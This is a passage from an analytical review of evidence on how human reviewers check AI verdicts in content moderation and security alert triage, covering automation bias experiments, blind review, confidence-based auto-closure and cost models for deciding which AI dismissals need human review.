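Studies that give the same posts to models and people avoid some of these problems, because they don't depend on anyone choosing to complain. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 520 posts that the social network Bluesky had labeled as rude and 786 random posts with no label. Two of the researchers and seven language models each judged every post independently, using Bluesky's definition of rudeness.

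The models agreed with Bluesky on 84% to 91% of the posts, and any two of the three human sources (Bluesky and the two researchers) agreed on 83% to 92%. On this task, then, a model disagreed with Bluesky's moderators about as often as another person would. The SOC studies lack this comparison between people. The similar rates don't show that the models were right, and the comparison assumes that people chose Bluesky's labels. The researchers inferred this because Bluesky had added over 80% of the labels at least a day after the post appeared, but a slow automated process could have caused the same delay.

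Agreement was higher on posts that Bluesky and both researchers judged the same way. The models flagged 95% to 98% of the posts that all three considered rude, but also 4% to 9% of those that all three considered acceptable. That would be a serious problem on a live platform, where rude posts are much rarer than in the test set, which is 40% rude. In the researchers' main collection of 4.3 million posts, Bluesky had labeled only 26 as rude, so they had to search more widely to find 520. A model that wrongly flagged 4% of acceptable posts would produce roughly 170,000 false alarms in that collection.

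The posts were also relatively simple to judge because they were in English, contained no images or links, and were not replies to other posts. Models do much worse when the meaning depends on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested them on reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use about themselves. For one of the slurs, some models agreed with the majority of human annotators less often than chance would predict (a negative kappa). WildGuard, a model built for moderation, did no better than chance on that word. A platform that relied on such a model could remove posts by the people its hate speech policy is meant to protect.

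Asking another person may not settle a disagreement either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared models that judge both images and text against a policy with 177 rules. When two models reached the same decision, they tended to cite similar rules, but when they disagreed, their citations diverged. Human annotators then chose which model's decision they preferred in cases of disagreement. Agreement between the annotators was low (kappa 0.27), so if a platform sent such a post to one reviewer, the next reviewer might well reverse the decision.

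If many disputes are close calls, a competent out-of-court body could overturn about half of them even if the platform's reviewers were equally competent. The 52% overturn rate for disputed removals at Appeals Centre Europe is consistent with that explanation, but also with careless moderation. Close calls are a less convincing explanation for the 83% of TikTok's hate speech refusals that the Centre overturned. They are even less convincing for a set of racist comments posted on Instagram after a Champions League football match, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. Meta's policy expressly forbids such comparisons, and the Centre disagreed with the decision to leave the comments up in all 20 cases it had reviewed.

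## Whether seeing the machine's verdict stops reviewers from disagreeing

When a reviewer sees a machine's verdict and agrees with it, the record doesn't show whether they checked the item and reached the same conclusion or accepted the verdict without much checking. An experiment can distinguish the two by attaching wrong verdicts to items whose true status is known, then comparing reviewers who see the verdicts with reviewers who don't. Bono ran such an experiment at Microsoft in 2025, and it is the basis for the proposal that analysts stop reviewing the emails an AI agent dismisses.

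### How Microsoft's trial worked

Bono started with 93 randomly selected emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors for analysts to catch. To create a miss, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that fit a similar harmless email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 received the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono created ten misses this way, and five false alarms by doing the reverse.

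The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each triaged 25 emails: four malicious and 19 harmless ones that the agent had classified correctly, one planted miss and one planted false alarm. Analysts could examine screenshots, the email's text and safe copies of attachments. They had to answer "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

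| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Information about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | None |
| Aware | 56 | Emails flagged by the agent came first | Verdict, short explanation and accuracy figures |
| Blind | 59 | Same as the Aware group | None |

Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its non-malicious verdicts were correct, and these rates held for the emails they received. Pay depended on speed and accuracy and ranged from $35 to $85 for anyone who made an honest effort. Analysts earned four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one. Bono excluded 13 other responses because they scored below 40%.

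### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

| Email | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent flagged it | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.37 |
| Harmless, agent dismissed it | Harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, agent wrongly flagged it | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |
| Malicious, agent wrongly dismissed it | Harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the verdict (46%) missed the threat, compared with 9 of the 52 in the control group (17%). The gap is 29 percentage points, but each analyst judged only one such email, and with so few decisions the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points.

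When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the rates were 54% and 48%, which is not a significant difference. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, and adds that the Aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group did. (The paper gives these times as 2.8 and 1.9 seconds, but they are presumably minutes, since nobody could work through 25 emails in under a minute.) But the sample is too small to rule out an effect, since the same calculation gives a range from 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 24 more.

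Before Microsoft's trial, it was unclear how far such results applied to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on work that suited their jobs, while many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks. Microsoft's trial used professional analysts and real emails and still found a large effect.

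The order of the emails may explain part of that effect. Aware analysts reached the dismissed emails after the flagged ones, when they may have been tired or expecting few further threats. The control group received its emails in random order. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts, so its miss rate would show how much the order mattered. Bono uses the Blind group to analyze productivity but does not report its error rates.

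### Bias or a reasonable use of the odds

Some of the Aware group's behavior may have been sensible. Under the trial's scoring, calling an email malicious improves the score on average if the chance that it is malicious exceeds 20%. Aware analysts knew that only about 5% of the agent's dismissals were wrong. To justify overruling one, they needed evidence about five times as likely to appear in a malicious email as in a harmless one. Control analysts had no reason to require evidence that strong.

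Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no judgments, separates how well people can tell two kinds of item apart from how much evidence they want before they say yes. It calculates sensitivity (d′) and the threshold (c) from two rates:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher c means that people want more evidence. For the emails the agent dismissed, the trial's rates give:

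| | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails recognized | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless emails called malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The two groups were about equally good at telling malicious emails from harmless ones. Seeing a "not malicious" verdict seems mainly to have made analysts demand more evidence before they called an email malicious. As a result, they raised fewer false alarms and missed more threats. The trial cannot show how much of the change was a justified response to the agent's accuracy and how much was automation bias.

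Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern among 290 members of the British public. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, some of them with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it lowered people's threshold for saying the theme was present. Participants who explored the evidence without receiving a recommendation kept about the same threshold as those with no AI, but they averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task made better judgments, but their thresholds shifted just as much. Because the word task is very different from security work, this is only weak evidence that expertise offers no protection.

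### Skip the dismissed emails or review them blind

Bono infers from the trial that people don't need to review the emails the agent dismisses. If the agent were as accurate as it was on the 93 emails, analysts who reviewed only the flagged emails would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. If it had 80% precision and recall, and 20% of emails were malicious, they would find about three times as many. In both cases, roughly 83% of the gain comes from skipping the dismissed emails and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

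Bono also reports no significant loss of protection, but the trial doesn't show that the protocol is safe. With an agent that has 80% recall, the protocol finds 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. Adjusting for the analysts' experience narrows the gap to four points. The published p-value implies that the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about eight.

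The same data also support the rival conclusion that analysts should review dismissed emails without seeing the agent's verdict. Control analysts recognized 83% of the malicious emails that the agent would have dismissed, so human review of those emails can work well if the verdict doesn't influence it.

The choice involves a trade-off. Suppose an agent dismisses 1,000 emails and 50 of them are malicious, in line with the 95% accuracy that Bono gave the Aware group. Applying the trial's rates gives these results:

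| Review of 1,000 dismissed emails | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Reviewers see the verdict | about 27 | about 23 | 133 |
| Reviewers do not see the verdict | about 41 | about 9 | 332 |

Hiding the verdict from reviewers catches about 14 more threats but raises 199 more false alarms. The best option depends on how much worse a missed threat is than a false alarm. If it is less than about five times as bad, reviewing nothing does the least harm. Between five and 14 times, showing reviewers the verdict is best, and above 14 times, hiding it is best. These break-even points leave out the time needed to read 1,000 emails, which would be 30 to 40 hours at the speeds in the trial, so the real ones are higher. The trial's scoring treated a missed threat as four times as bad as a false alarm, which favors Bono's protocol. A company that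 has lost money to a phishing attack might choose a much higher ratio.

The calculation extrapolates from the trial's rates, and real results could differ greatly. The planted misses were emails that the agent had correctly classified as malicious. Emails that the agent actually misses may be harder for people too, in which case both kinds of review would catch fewer. Analysts who find threats in only 5% of emails may also become less suspicious than the control group, whose emails were 20% malicious. And the control group differed from the Aware group in email order as well as in what it could see.

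### Keeping a review blind

An analyst who opens a folder of dismissed emails already knows the agent's verdict, even if the screen doesn't show it. To keep the review blind, a SOC would have to mix dismissed emails with flagged ones and remove anything that gives the verdict away.

An experiment with clinicians suggests that knowing an AI has withheld an estimate can also affect judgment. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes how 259 clinicians were asked to treat patients presented in short case histories. Each patient was short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. Clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that estimated how likely each cause was. For a random half of the clinicians, a message saying that the AI deferred to the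 clinician replaced all of its wrong estimates and a few correct ones.

| Conditions where the AI was wrong or held back | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Clinician saw the wrong estimate | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI said it deferred to the clinician | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the AI's wrong estimates brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing estimate as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm that it did not mean this. The AI's estimates for the patient's other conditions also stayed visible and may have distracted them. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used AI at work and by two points among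 those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference.

In a less strict version of blind review, reviewers record a decision, then see the AI's answer and can change their minds. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own estimate before seeing an AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to move their estimate across an important cutoff. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 errors are about 7% of all assessments, a rate that isn't comparable with Microsoft's 46% because the AI was right in many of the 560. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, though it seemed to make them larger.

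### Agreement rates measured after the verdict

The same machine can have very different agreement rates depending on whether reviewers see its verdict. In the 1,000-email example, the agent is 95% accurate in both cases. Reviewers who see its verdict overrule it 160 times, an agreement rate of 84%, while reviewers who don't see it give a different answer 373 times, an agreement rate of 63%.

Most of the extra agreement is correct. Of the 213 additional emails on which informed reviewers agree with the agent, 199 are harmless and 14 are malicious. So a higher agreement rate does not prove that reviewers stop thinking once they see the verdict. But it does not independently confirm that the machine is right either, because the verdict influenced the reviewers. Only 27 of the 160 overrides are correct, so a manager who investigated only the overrides might conclude that reviewers add little,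 and would not learn of the 23 threats that both the agent and the reviewers missed.

A second reviewer doesn't solve the problem if both people read the machine's verdict first. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement between people who saw the same suggestion may overstate the quality of their work.

In one experiment, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. All of them could accept a figure with one click, but to reject one, half also had to enter the correct value. This extra effort led them to reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the other half). A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. Workers skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

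Elastic's one-click "Close Case: AI Correct" button creates a similar imbalance, because an analyst who disagrees still has to choose a reason and explain it. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and analysts catch 15 of the errors without overruling any correct verdicts. The agreement rate is 85%. If the button then leads busy analysts to look less closely and they catch only 10, the rate rises to 90%. That looks like an improvement on the dashboard, but the AI is no better and twice as many errors get through. The button might instead save time on cases that analysts have already checked properly, and the agreement rate would not show which was happening.

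Recording a reviewer's answer before and after showing the AI's verdict lets researchers measure independent agreement separately from the verdict's effect. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, did this with 51 high-school students who looked for arthritis in knee X-rays. The design still depends on knowing the right answers. The AI's help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when answers were scored against the labels in a public database. One radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again and considered 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant.

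The AI had learned from the same database's labels, so if it repeated a labeling error, students who agreed with it were marked correct and students who noticed the error were marked wrong. A SOC that judges its AI and its new analysts by past closing decisions could make the same mistake. The students had no medical training and the three graders often disagreed, so the exact numbers matter less than how much they changed with the choice of labels.

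### Reviewers who ignore the machine

People can also trust a machine too little. Analysts who ignore a system because of its past mistakes, as Elastic's once did, will also ignore it when it is right. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation.

Microsoft's trial also contains some evidence of this. Aware analysts called 14% of the correctly dismissed emails malicious, although they knew that 95% of the agent's dismissals were correct. They also called 12% of the correctly flagged emails harmless. The same analysts accepted many of the agent's errors.

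Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied both problems in a military setting. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers call algorithm aversion.

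That 45% probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the AI. The paper describes the analysis as limited to trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But the analysis covers 1,592 trials, which is about how many there would be if it included every easy trial with AI advice (702 people × five rounds × 45% with advice ≈ 1,580). The cadets' numbers match in the same way. The analysis therefore seems to count people as rejecting the advice when they had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in their own judgment, not because they distrust the AI.

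*ContextBuddy* (2025), which introduces a tool for SOC analysts, notes that delaying an AI's recommendation may lead experienced analysts to rely on it too little. Blind review could make this problem worse, because analysts who have already committed to a verdict may defend it when they see the AI's. One remedy is to send conflicting verdicts to a different person, who has no earlier decision to defend.

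### Confidence displays and explanations

Many triage tools show the AI's confidence or the reasons for its verdict, which should help reviewers decide when to disagree. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but they can also increase it. In Microsoft's trial, every wrong verdict came with a plausible explanation. The Aware group saw both the verdict and the explanation, so the trial cannot show which one led analysts to miss threats.

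*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that people accepted an AI's answer more readily when it sounded definite, whether or not it was right. The researchers gave a phishing task to 34 people and a network intrusion task to 24, none of them professional analysts. Each person judged only six emails or four samples of network traffic, half of them with help from an AI. With the AI's help, people raised fewer false alarms in the phishing task and missed fewer attacks in the intrusion task. But everyone in the intrusion task worked alone first, so practice may explain some of that improvement. The AI models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also several generations old.

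West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that their adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public responded almost identically to both descriptions. The adviser's accuracy did not depend on the description, so the experiment shows that the cadets noticed the description, but not that it helped them catch errors.

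In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared ways of explaining an AI's recommendations about security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each handled four simulated alerts with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
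| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Less experienced participants sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. The results suggest that analysts do better with something they can examine than with a confidence score alone. But every participant received an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. Rajhans does not report how often participants accepted a wrong recommendation. An explanation that made people trust a mostly accurate AI more would raise the share of correct decisions even if people caught fewer of the AI's errors.

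Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, report much larger effects, but from a simulation with no human participants. They assumed that analysts who see a raw confidence score escalate an alert only if the score is at least 70%, while those who see a corrected score and a recommendation escalate at about 9%, the right threshold if a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. With one of their two detection models, switching from the first display to the second cut missed attacks from 32,490 to 2,286 but raised false alarms from 9,285 to 20,396. The simulation shows how much the escalation threshold matters, but it doesn't test whether a new display would persuade real analysts to adopt the lower one. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a human study of that question but have not carried it out.

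### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The most favorable evidence about AI-assisted analysts comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The Alliance, a nonprofit industry group, randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to investigate two simulated alerts either by hand or with an AI product from Dropzone AI. Analysts with the AI finished 45% faster on an alert about unauthorized access to Amazon cloud storage and 61% faster on one about failed logins to a Microsoft account system.

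The size of the accuracy gain is less clear. The Alliance reports that analysts with the AI were 22% more accurate on one alert and 29% more accurate on the other. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy scores of 97% with the AI against 86% without it, and 85% against 81%, gains of 11 and four percentage points. The two sets of figures may measure different things, because Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* describes the larger gains as accuracy "in identifying required actions", which is narrower than overall accuracy.

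Dropzone AI sells the product that the study tested. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) states that the company is a corporate member and supported the project but had no influence on the research. On its website, Dropzone AI advertises the results as independent but also says that the Alliance partnered with it. Random assignment makes the speed results more credible than those of a customer survey, but two alerts are a small sample of SOC work.

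Virtualization Review interprets the analysts' confidence ratings, which averaged 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4 in both groups, as a sign that they did not rely too heavily on the AI. Equal confidence is poor evidence of that, because analysts who accept a wrong verdict can feel as sure as those who have checked a correct one. A test of over-reliance needs some wrong AI verdicts, and neither the Alliance's announcement nor Virtualization Review's account mentions any. The study also covered only escalated alerts, in which an analyst has to confirm a malicious finding. It did not test wrong dismissals, which caused the significant harm in Microsoft's trial.

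## Which items a machine may dismiss without human review

A SOC can't have a person read every alert that the machine wants to dismiss, but it can compare the cost of reading one with the loss that reading it is likely to prevent. Review is worthwhile when

p × r × M > C + (1 − p) × f × F

On the left, p is the chance that the item is harmful, r is the chance that the reviewer recognizes a harmful item, and M is the cost of missing one. On the right, C is the cost of the review itself. The chance that the reviewer flags a harmless item is f, and F is the cost of the unnecessary work that follows.

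### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, an analyst takes ten minutes to review an alert, at a cost of $10. The analyst wrongly escalates 5% of harmless alerts, and each mistake wastes another $40 in staff time, which adds about $2 to the average cost of a review. One in 1,000 of the alerts the machine dismisses is part of an attack, and a missed attack costs the company $20,000.

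An analyst who recognizes 80% of the attacks saves the company 0.001 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $16 per alert, more than the $12 the review costs. An analyst who recognizes only half of them saves $10, so the company would do better to leave the alerts unread.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Saving per alert | Saving minus cost | Review pays if attacks exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $16 | $4 | 1 in 1,333 alerts |
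| 60% | $12 | $0 | 1 in 1,000 alerts |
| 50% | $10 | −$2 | 1 in 833 alerts |
| 20% | $4 | −$8 | 1 in 333 alerts |

Actual catch rates can be above or below the 60% threshold. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts caught 83% of the planted misses without seeing the AI's verdict and 54% when they saw it. Those who worked without the verdict also raised more false alarms, which would make each review more expensive.

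The cost of wrongly dismissing an alert is easy to overstate, because another alert from the same attack may stay open. If another alert would reveal the attack four times out of five, the expected cost of a missed alert falls from $20,000 to $4,000. Even a perfect reviewer would then save only $4 for every $12 spent on review.

Automation also changes the cost of a review. Elastic reports that an investigation that used to take a person 30 minutes now takes its agents under three, and analysts can then close the case with one click. If reading the agents' summary cost $1 instead of $10 and lowered the analyst's catch rate to 50%, review would save $10 for $3, a better return than the slower, more careful review in the example. The benefit disappears if analysts stop catching anything because they can close a case in seconds.

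The same calculation helps explain why Elastic leaves bug reports to people. By a rough estimate, analysts had accepted six of every 70 reports its AI rejected, so about 9% of the rejections were wrong. If 45 minutes of an engineer's time costs $75 and the engineer recognizes 80% of the valid reports, reviewing a rejection is worthwhile when a missed flaw would cost more than about $1,100, and few companies would put the cost of a serious flaw that low.

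### Closing by confidence

A team can estimate most of these quantities from its payroll and past incidents, but it is harder to estimate the chance that a particular dismissed alert is harmful. Many products use the AI's stated confidence as a substitute. In an example from the security company AgileBlue's documentation, its Sapphire AI closes a case with a benign verdict and a confidence score of 80 after a ten-minute timer runs out. If further alerts lower the confidence below 80 or change the verdict, the case goes to an analyst immediately.

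If a score of 80 meant an 80% chance of being right, one in five of these closures would be wrong. In the example above, review by a good analyst is worthwhile even when as few as one in 1,333 is wrong. A score like this may still separate safe closures from risky ones, but a team can find out only by comparing past scores with what the alerts turned out to be.

Elastic's SOC has decided to let AI close 12% of its cases without human review. In *How Elastic's SOC decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own*, Musquez, a senior security automation engineer at the company, reports how accurate the AI was at each confidence level and provides the database query for the calculation, which other teams can run on their own cases.

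Elastic's reported overall agreement rate of 92% would not have been enough on its own to justify letting the AI close 12 of every 100 cases. At that rate, the AI and the analyst would disagree on eight cases in 100. The 12 could include none or all of those eight, so their error rate could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds. Breaking down agreement by the AI's confidence narrows that range. The breakdown is most useful if it separates "false positive" verdicts from "real" ones, because the dangerous cases are those that the AI confidently called false positives and analysts closed as real. Even this breakdown would miss attacks that both the AI and the analyst overlooked, because it still uses the analyst's decision as the standard.

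Other teams decide by type of case. Swimlane's *How AI Can Deliver Clear and Defensible SOC Verdicts* recommends automatic closure for types of case in which the AI matches analysts at least 98% of the time, and one-click confirmation at 90%. Agreement is measured in "shadow mode", in which analysts reach their verdicts independently, so the AI's verdict can't influence theirs. But if fewer than 2% of the cases of some type are real attacks, an AI that dismisses every one of them will still qualify for automatic closure.

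### REFINE's limit on missed threats

Chen and colleagues designed REFINE to keep missed threats below a set limit rather than to reach a required level of agreement.

REFINE improves the written instructions that a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main tests, follows when it triages alerts. A model reads 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions and drafts the instructions. The system then tries the draft on five alerts at a time, giving priority to threats that the draft wrongly dismissed, and a model revises the text up to three times. The system tests a revision on all 100 alerts only if that revision caught every threat in its batch, then deploys the most accurate version that missed no threat. If no version qualifies, people continue to triage the alerts.

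In one training run, on alerts about the theft of Windows credentials, the limit lowered overall accuracy. One version of the instructions was right on 94 of the 100 alerts but dismissed one of the eight threats. REFINE rejected it and chose a version that was right on 91 and dismissed no threats.

The researchers trained REFINE on four kinds of alert and then tested each set of instructions on 150 alerts from a later period. The results below are averages of three runs, and the last column follows from the published accuracy and recall.

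| Kind of alert | Threats in the test | Recall | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs on a computer | 60 | 80.7% | 76% |
| Theft of Windows credentials | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Command and control | 5 | 100% | 98% |

REFINE dismissed about 12 of the 60 threats among alerts about suspicious programs. The same model without special instructions dismissed about 14, so training made it only slightly safer. ACE and GEPA, two rival methods that optimize for accuracy, did much worse. ACE, which builds up a long list of rules, recognized 99% of the threats in its training sample but only 58% in the later test, and GEPA recognized 49%.

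The credential alerts also changed between the two periods, but REFINE's mistakes on them were less serious. Nearly 88% of the harmless alerts in the later test came from programs that had not appeared in training, such as new security tools and the applications of newly hired employees. REFINE sent many of these to analysts, which added to their work, but it missed no attacks. Chen and colleagues accept that a perfect result on past alerts does not guarantee one on future alerts.

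### What a perfect score proves

The command-and-control result looks like the strongest in the table, with 98% of harmless alerts closed and no threat missed. But the test contained only five threats. If a system misses each threat with probability m, its chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is therefore

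m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With only five threats, the true miss rate could be as high as 45%, because a system that misses 45% of such attacks would still catch all five about one time in 20. The upper limit is 15% for the 19 credential threats and 4% for the 66 phishing emails. The three runs don't change these limits because they all used the same threats.

A system would have to catch all of 299 threats to show, with the same confidence, that it misses less than 1% of attacks. The same limit applies to dismissals. If analysts checked 500 high-confidence dismissals and found no errors, up to 0.6% of such dismissals could still be attacks, which is eight times the rate at which paying a good reviewer becomes worthwhile in the example.

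The formula also assumes that the test threats are new to the system and resemble the ones it will face later. REFINE's training sample for suspicious programs contained 40 threats, and the chosen instructions caught all of them. The formula would put the miss rate below about 7%, but the system missed 19% of threats in the later test. REFINE had chosen those instructions because they caught all 40 threats, so the perfect score was not an independent test. The attacks may also have changed in the meantime.

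### Dismissals based on empty searches

The evidence behind a dismissal is another guide to its risk. In the ALERT-BENCH study of 1,247 alerts, Tsegai and colleagues recorded every search that five designs of AI agent made before reaching a verdict. The agents wrongly dismissed attack alerts 602 times in total, and in 211 of those cases their searches had returned no records.

Agents also correctly dismissed 937 harmless alerts without finding any records. Attacks therefore made up 18% of the dismissals without records, compared with about 9% of the other dismissals. Having a person review every dismissal without records would have added 1,148 reviews to the 6,235 investigations and could have recovered about a third of the missed attacks.

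Searching longer did not reliably help. One design, ReAct, escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when all its searches returned results, but only 11.9% after two searches had returned nothing. Although a dismissal can end an investigation permanently, four of the five designs made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

Disagreement between designs was more informative. At least one of the five escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, whereas the best single design escalated only 134. A SOC could run all five and close an alert only if every one of them dismissed it. The published counts allow a comparison of that policy with the best single design and with AIDA, the system that the researchers built afterwards:

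| The SOC closes an alert if | Alerts left for people | Attack alerts closed | Attacks as a share of closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best single design dismisses it | 135 | 91 | 8.2% |
| All five designs dismiss it | 342 | 26 | 2.9% |
| AIDA dismisses it | 230 | 7 | 0.7% |

### What AIDA changed

AIDA treats an empty search as a gap in the evidence that the agent may need to fill. It requires more evidence to dismiss an item than to escalate one, so it made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing and 2.3 before escalating.

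AIDA had at least one record for every attack alert when it made its final decision. Ten of its attack investigations included an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for the earlier designs. AIDA dismissed four of those ten, which were more than half of its seven misses, so an empty search was still a sign of a difficult case. In three of the seven misses, the alert's log entry differed from a harmless entry elsewhere in the data only in its time and process number, so nobody could have classified the alert from that entry alone.

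AIDA's final judge overturned the first agent's verdict on 31 alerts, each time correctly changing an escalation to a dismissal. These changes reduced false alarms but caught no attacks that the first agent had missed. In a second simulated network, the first agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert. The other two agents accepted that thin evidence, and AIDA missed the attack. Agreement among agents that read the same records is weak support for closing an alert.

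A better search cost little compared with a person's time. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, while the best single design cost under two cents. For the 1,247 alerts, the difference was about $116, or $1.38 for each additional attack alert found.

Whether a person should still check AIDA's dismissals depends heavily on the share of alerts that are attacks. In the test, 18% of alerts were attacks, and one in 145 of AIDA's dismissals was an attack. With the invented costs from the example and a reviewer who catches 80% of attacks, checking a dismissal would cost $12 and save about $110 on average. If only 1% of a SOC's alerts were attacks, and AIDA were as accurate on attacks and on other alerts as it was in the test, about one in 3,150 dismissals would be an attack. Checking a dismissal would then save about $5 on average, less than the $12 cost.

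### A model in which more review lowers detection

A mathematical model of a SOC seems to point to a stronger conclusion, that too much human review makes a company less safe. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated three layers of detection software that together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Human reviewers then check some share of the flags, which can be written as s. They correctly confirm 90% of the attacks they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless events:

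Attacks detected = 0.984 × (0.90 × s + 1 − s)

Harmless events flagged = 0.143 × (0.05 × s + 1 − s)

When reviewers check 12% of the flags, the system detects 97.1% of attacks and raises false alarms on 12.6% of harmless events. When they check every flag, false alarms fall to 0.7%, but detection also falls to 88.5%.

The model assumes that reviewers see only what the software has flagged, so they can confirm or discard a detection but never add one. It also counts every unreviewed flag as an attack stopped. Under these assumptions, reviewers cannot improve detection, and any attack they wrongly discard lowers it. A reviewer who is 90% accurate loses a tenth of the attacks in the flags they check. The result does not apply to the review of dismissed alerts, where a reviewer can only add detections.

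It also doesn't show that reviewing every flag is a mistake. Among 100,000 events, 2% of them attacks as in the simulation, reviewers who checked every flag would dismiss about 197 real attacks and 13,300 false alarms. Leaving aside the expense of review, this would be worthwhile unless a missed attack was more than about 68 times as harmful as a false alarm. A company whose automatic response locks employees out of their accounts might accept that tradeoff, but one that protects a power station probably would not.

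Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies between none and all. Their two equations don't produce that result, because both rates change linearly with the share of flags reviewed. With fixed costs, the best choice is either to review nothing or to review as much as the analysts' time allows. A middle amount could be best if reviewers became less accurate as their workload grew, or if they checked the most doubtful flags first, but the simulation includes neither. The researchers acknowledge that more review becomes attractive if the automatic response sometimes fails.

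The software in this simulation would dismiss about 84,000 of the 100,000 events, including 33 attacks. A reviewer who read all the dismissed events and recognized 90% of the attacks would find about 30. Because only about one in 2,500 dismissed events is an attack, this review would cost more than it saved, given the costs in the worked example.

The paper also derives where a detector should draw the line between flagging and dismissing. If harmless and harmful events each produce a bell curve of scores with the same spread, the best line depends on this ratio:

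(cost of a false alarm × share of harmless events) / (cost of a miss × share of attacks)

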